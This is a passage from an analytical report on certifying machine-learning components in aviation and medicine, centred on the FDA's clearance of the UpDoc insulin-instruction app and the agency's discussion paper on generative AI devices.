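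Knowing how a model was made can reveal faults that testing would miss. Suppose all the technical_failure reports in the training data come from one airline, which puts a form number at the top of every page. The classifier may learn to rely on the form number instead of the description of the failure. If the test reports come from the same airline, the error rate will be misleadingly low. An auditor who examines the data could notice the form number in minutes and ask for tests on reports from other airlines.

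Development evidence also matters more when failures must be very rare, because demonstrating an extremely low failure rate by testing would take too long to be practical. A manufacturer whose component could cause a crash therefore can't rely on tests alone, and some of the other evidence it needs comes from records of an orderly development process. It is uncertain how much confidence those records justify, as Littlewood and Strigini found for conventional software.

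*Building Trust in the Skies* criticises language models because a safety engineer can't trace a recommendation to its source. That is a serious fault when a model answers a question about maintenance rules from memory. It is less of a problem for a classifier, because a label should depend only on the report the model is given, and an analyst can read that report to check whether the label fits.

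Behavioural evidence therefore seems enough for a classifier when an error rate of around 1% is tolerable, the labels are easy to check, and the inputs in use resemble the test sample. A language model could meet that standard. That evidence would be far too weak for a component whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and the missing records would probably rule out a language model for that role.

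### Certifying the system around the classifier

An authority may not need to certify the classifier by itself. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), which describes an attempt to apply a certification catalogue to software that recognises facial emotions, notes that certification typically applies to whole systems rather than isolated components. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue, much as Bloomfield and Rushby do, that a large pretrained model should be a constrained assistant whose outputs other components check, not the trusted core of a system.

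Zheng and colleagues also recommend that a model return more than a bare answer. In the example, the classifier could give its confidence and the passage it based the label on, and answer "unknown" when a report falls outside the ODD. Other parts of the system, or an analyst, could then decide what to do with a doubtful label. Each addition would need its own measurements.

EASA makes a related distinction for tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is fit for purpose. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

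An analyst could read and label every report before seeing the model's label. The classifier would then save no reading, but the analyst could recheck any report where the two labels differed. Suppose instead that analysts read reports labelled runway_incursion on the day they arrive and leave the others for a month. They would soon notice a bird strike in the urgent pile, but a runway incursion labelled "other" could go unnoticed for a month. The authority would be relying on the classifier for every unread report, so it would need evidence about how many incursions the classifier misses.

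## What have medical-device regulators accepted so far?

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared what the company calls the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". The announcement appears to refer to clearance K253281, dated 23 December 2025. That clearance covers an app, also called UpDoc, that helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan.

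### What the FDA cleared

A clinician sets up the plan in a web portal, choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports her glucose readings, meals, symptoms and whether she took her insulin. She can type these, say them aloud or enter them in a chat, and the app can receive readings directly from a glucose meter.

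FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes two services that run on a remote server, a conversation service called the UpDoc Agent and a clinical service. It doesn't fully explain how they divide the work, but the software computes the insulin instructions from the clinician's parameters, presumably in the clinical service. If so, the UpDoc Agent does not choose the dose, and the fixed rule for computing the instructions constrains the agent.

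The public documents supply most parts of a competence claim, but they don't give a bound on failure. The conditions are that the patient is an adult with type 2 diabetes and a prescription, and the task is to give instructions that follow the clinician's plan. The app also has some detection and a fallback, since it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if she reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover.

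The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav, which also calculates a patient's next insulin dose. In a summary that FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, the company reports that both devices adjust the dose according to how far glucose is from a target range, and that both limit the size of each adjustment. But d-Nav's patients type their readings on a keypad or transfer them from a meter. Its record is therefore relevant to UpDoc's dose calculation but not to its use of speech or chat, which the company lists as a key difference.

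The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and its ease of use. Patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks in the usability studies, and the FDA concluded that they could do so without errors that would compromise safety. The company did no clinical testing, and the decision summary marks both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "not applicable". The software tests may well have included spoken readings, but neither document reports how often the app gets them right.

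### A misheard glucose reading

Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin a day. Her target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL, the example in the company's summary, and no adjustment may exceed 20%, UpDoc's default limit. The rest of the plan is invented. The software averages her last three fasting readings, leaves the dose alone if the average is in the target range, and raises it by 10% if the average is higher.

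This morning her meter shows 115. She says "one fifteen", and the conversation service records 150.

| | Correct reading | Misheard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier readings | 120, 124 | 120, 124 |
| Today's reading | 115 | 150 |
| Average of the three | 119.7 | 131.3 |
| Result of the rule | In range, no change | Too high, raise by 10% |
| Next dose | 20 units | 22 units |

Every check passes because the value is a whole number in the right field, 150 is a common reading for someone with diabetes, and the increase is half of what the limit allows. The clinical service has correctly applied the rule to a corrupted value that the patient never reported.

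Two extra units may do little harm, but an error in a low reading is more dangerous. If her meter shows 65 and the service transcribes it as 165, the average rises from 103 to 136.3, and the app raises her dose when it should tell her to eat something sweet.

The limits restrict the damage such errors can do. The 20% limit applies to each adjustment, so four consecutive 20% increases would more than double the dose. The clinician can allow an increase as often as every three days. The maximum dose in the plan would eventually stop the increases. A newly reported symptom might stop them sooner, though the patient may report it through the same conversation service. If she says she felt "a bit wobbly" and the service doesn't record a symptom, the app won't lock.

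Transferring readings directly from a glucose meter avoids the problem because no model has to interpret the number. For spoken readings, the app could show the value and ask the patient to confirm it. The benefit depends on how carefully people read the screen, which a usability study can measure.

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reaches a similar view of the risk. If the dose rule is fixed, the main question is whether the model extracts the right facts and sends them to the right place. Even a low error rate could matter. If the service got 1 in 100 spoken readings wrong, a patient who reported one a day would have three or four wrong values a year.

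### Changes approved in advance

The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the company may make later without a new submission. These changes include new types of insulin, a different default target range, more languages for the app's instructions and new ways to enter data, such as voice commands. (The decision summary mentions six categories of change but lists five, which is also the number in the company's summary.) If the company departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it has to submit the device again.

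Every permitted change must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same inputs must always give the same dose. The changed software must pass every test before the company releases it. Data imported from another source must exactly match manually entered values, and every unit conversion must be correct.

The exact-match requirement is easy to meet for a Bluetooth meter. If it also covers voice commands, the company can only test it on a sample of recordings. As with the insurer's emails, about 300 recordings without an error would support an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. The decision summary doesn't give the number of tests, so we can't tell what a 100% pass rate would show about speech.

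The plan also doesn't list a new language model among the permitted changes. According to its summary, the company will evaluate any change outside the plan to decide whether that change needs a new submission. The company would therefore be the first to judge whether a new model could significantly affect safety, even though a new model may mishear different patients than the old one did while the dosing logic stays unchanged.

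### Has the FDA really cleared a language model?

Neither FDA document mentions a language model. Innolitics points out that the public record does not name a foundation model (the general-purpose model on which a product is built) or give a version, prompt or decoding settings. According to press reports from 2024, UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, but the reports don't establish which models were in the device that the FDA reviewed. One of the company's patents describes a language model that fills in set fields from a conversation and a separate algorithm that determines the dose. This fits the FDA's description, but the product may differ from the patent.

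A clinical trial at Stanford University tested an earlier voice system, which Innolitics treats as the origin of UpDoc. The trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before those press reports, so its results wouldn't show the error rate of the present configuration.

When UpDoc made its announcement, Innolitics wasn't sure it concerned K253281 and suggested there might be a newer clearance. The announcement describes a platform that also arranges laboratory tests and documents care in patients' records, whereas K253281 covers insulin instructions. By August, Innolitics was treating K253281 as the language-model device. *The Weekly Inference*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, also treats it that way and says UpDoc succeeded by keeping the model away from the decisions.

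The government's account is different. After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. A second, newer clearance wouldn't resolve the contradiction, because that device would also count as enabled by generative AI. Perhaps the FDA doesn't use the term for a device whose language model only collects data, or perhaps the version it reviewed had no language model. The spokesperson may also have been mistaken. Until the FDA or the company explains, K253281 is good evidence that the agency accepts conversational data entry for a fixed dose rule, but weaker evidence that it has accepted a language model.

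Other products have come close to authorisation without receiving it. The FDA has given a "breakthrough" designation, meant to speed up development and review, to several generative tools, including one that drafts reports on chest X-rays. It has also admitted generative products to a pilot programme in which companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

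In Europe, a language-model system called Prof. Valmed has reportedly been certified as a medical device. How far this goes beyond UpDoc depends on Prof. Valmed's certified intended use. If a system finds information for a doctor, the doctor can check it, but when a system advises patients directly, there is usually no doctor to check the advice.

### The FDA's proposal for generative devices

FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is a request for comments, not guidance. The agency is considering a different approach because its usual methods suit software with limited inputs and fixed outputs. Generative devices can accept open-ended inputs and give different answers to similar ones, so testing every possible input isn't practical (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

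The FDA would first place each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the output is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the ranking. Functions for patients may also rank higher than functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

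UpDoc's conversation service has no obvious place on the grid. It gives no advice of its own if the clinical service determines the dose, but a misheard reading can still have serious consequences. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the agency's existing risk classes.

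The next step is modeled on how medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without being tested on every case they might meet. The company would test the device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA proposes ten areas to test. The table shows five of them, with invented examples for a diabetes app.

| Area | What the tests would cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
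| Staying within scope | Embedded instructions, gradual drift off the task, unnecessary refusals | A patient insists on a dose above her maximum |
| Uncertainty | False confidence, and when to defer to a clinician | The recording is too noisy to make out the number |
| Quantities | Unit conversions, implausible values | A patient says "6.4", which is 115 mg/dL in the unit used in Britain |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs | A patient gives the same reading in five different ways |
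| Subgroups | Dialects, accents, levels of literacy | Speakers with various accents say "fifteen" and "fifty" |

The tests would apply to the finished device as patients will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". The result would therefore apply only to the configuration tested, like the insurer's error rate. A recorded glucose value is easy to score, but for open-ended answers the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician, much as the rules for driverless vehicles refer to a competent human driver.

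Confirmation could mean running the device on old patient data, letting it process live cases without showing anyone the output, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases, or conducting a prospective study, though not every device would need one. The FDA has not yet worked out how large the samples should be and asks for advice.

### Updates to someone else's model

After a change, the company might have to rerun the benchmarks and compare the results with those from before the device went on sale. A predetermined change control plan could describe how to do this. This is simple enough when the company makes the change itself, but many devices will depend on a model that another company can update. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics asked the agency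 in 2024 whether a nightly performance test would be enough to catch an unannounced change.

The FDA also suggests that model developers could give it confidential files on their models, covering the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. A device manufacturer could then refer to the file without seeing the developer's secrets. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a gel-capsule maker telling the FDA what the capsule contains so that a drug company can use it. The files would be voluntary, and the agency acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose much. Submitting a file would not get the model approved for any use, so the manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device works.

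### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards?

The FDA's most contentious question is whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company. Its clients would benefit from cheaper approval, but it is right that monitoring can reveal problems that no earlier test covered.

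Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will follow through. The agency said in older guidance that data from after release can settle some questions about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to act on this. Lenz also raises the more basic problem that a company derives its pass marks from written requirements for the device, and the FDA doesn't discuss how to write these for a device whose outputs vary. The requirement for a spoken glucose value is easy to write, because the recorded number must equal the number the patient said. It is much harder to write one for a conversation about whether chest pain needs urgent care.

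Monitoring also works only if someone finds the errors. A misheard 150 looks like any other reading in UpDoc's records, so a reviewer would have to listen to the recording or compare the value with the meter's memory. By then, the patient may have taken the wrong dose for days. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because current standards were too loose. In her experience, vendors don't always make sure their products keep working well.

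Opinions were already divided before the discussion paper came out. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. When the FDA asked separately about monitoring AI devices, MedTech Dive found a similar split, with patients calling for stronger reporting and device companies opposing new requirements. The comment period on the discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of submissions.

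Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. Until then, individual clearances may set the precedent. They did so for change control plans, which the FDA began to accept in 2020, before Congress authorised them. Steptoe expects companies that follow UpDoc to let the model make a little more of the decision with each new product.
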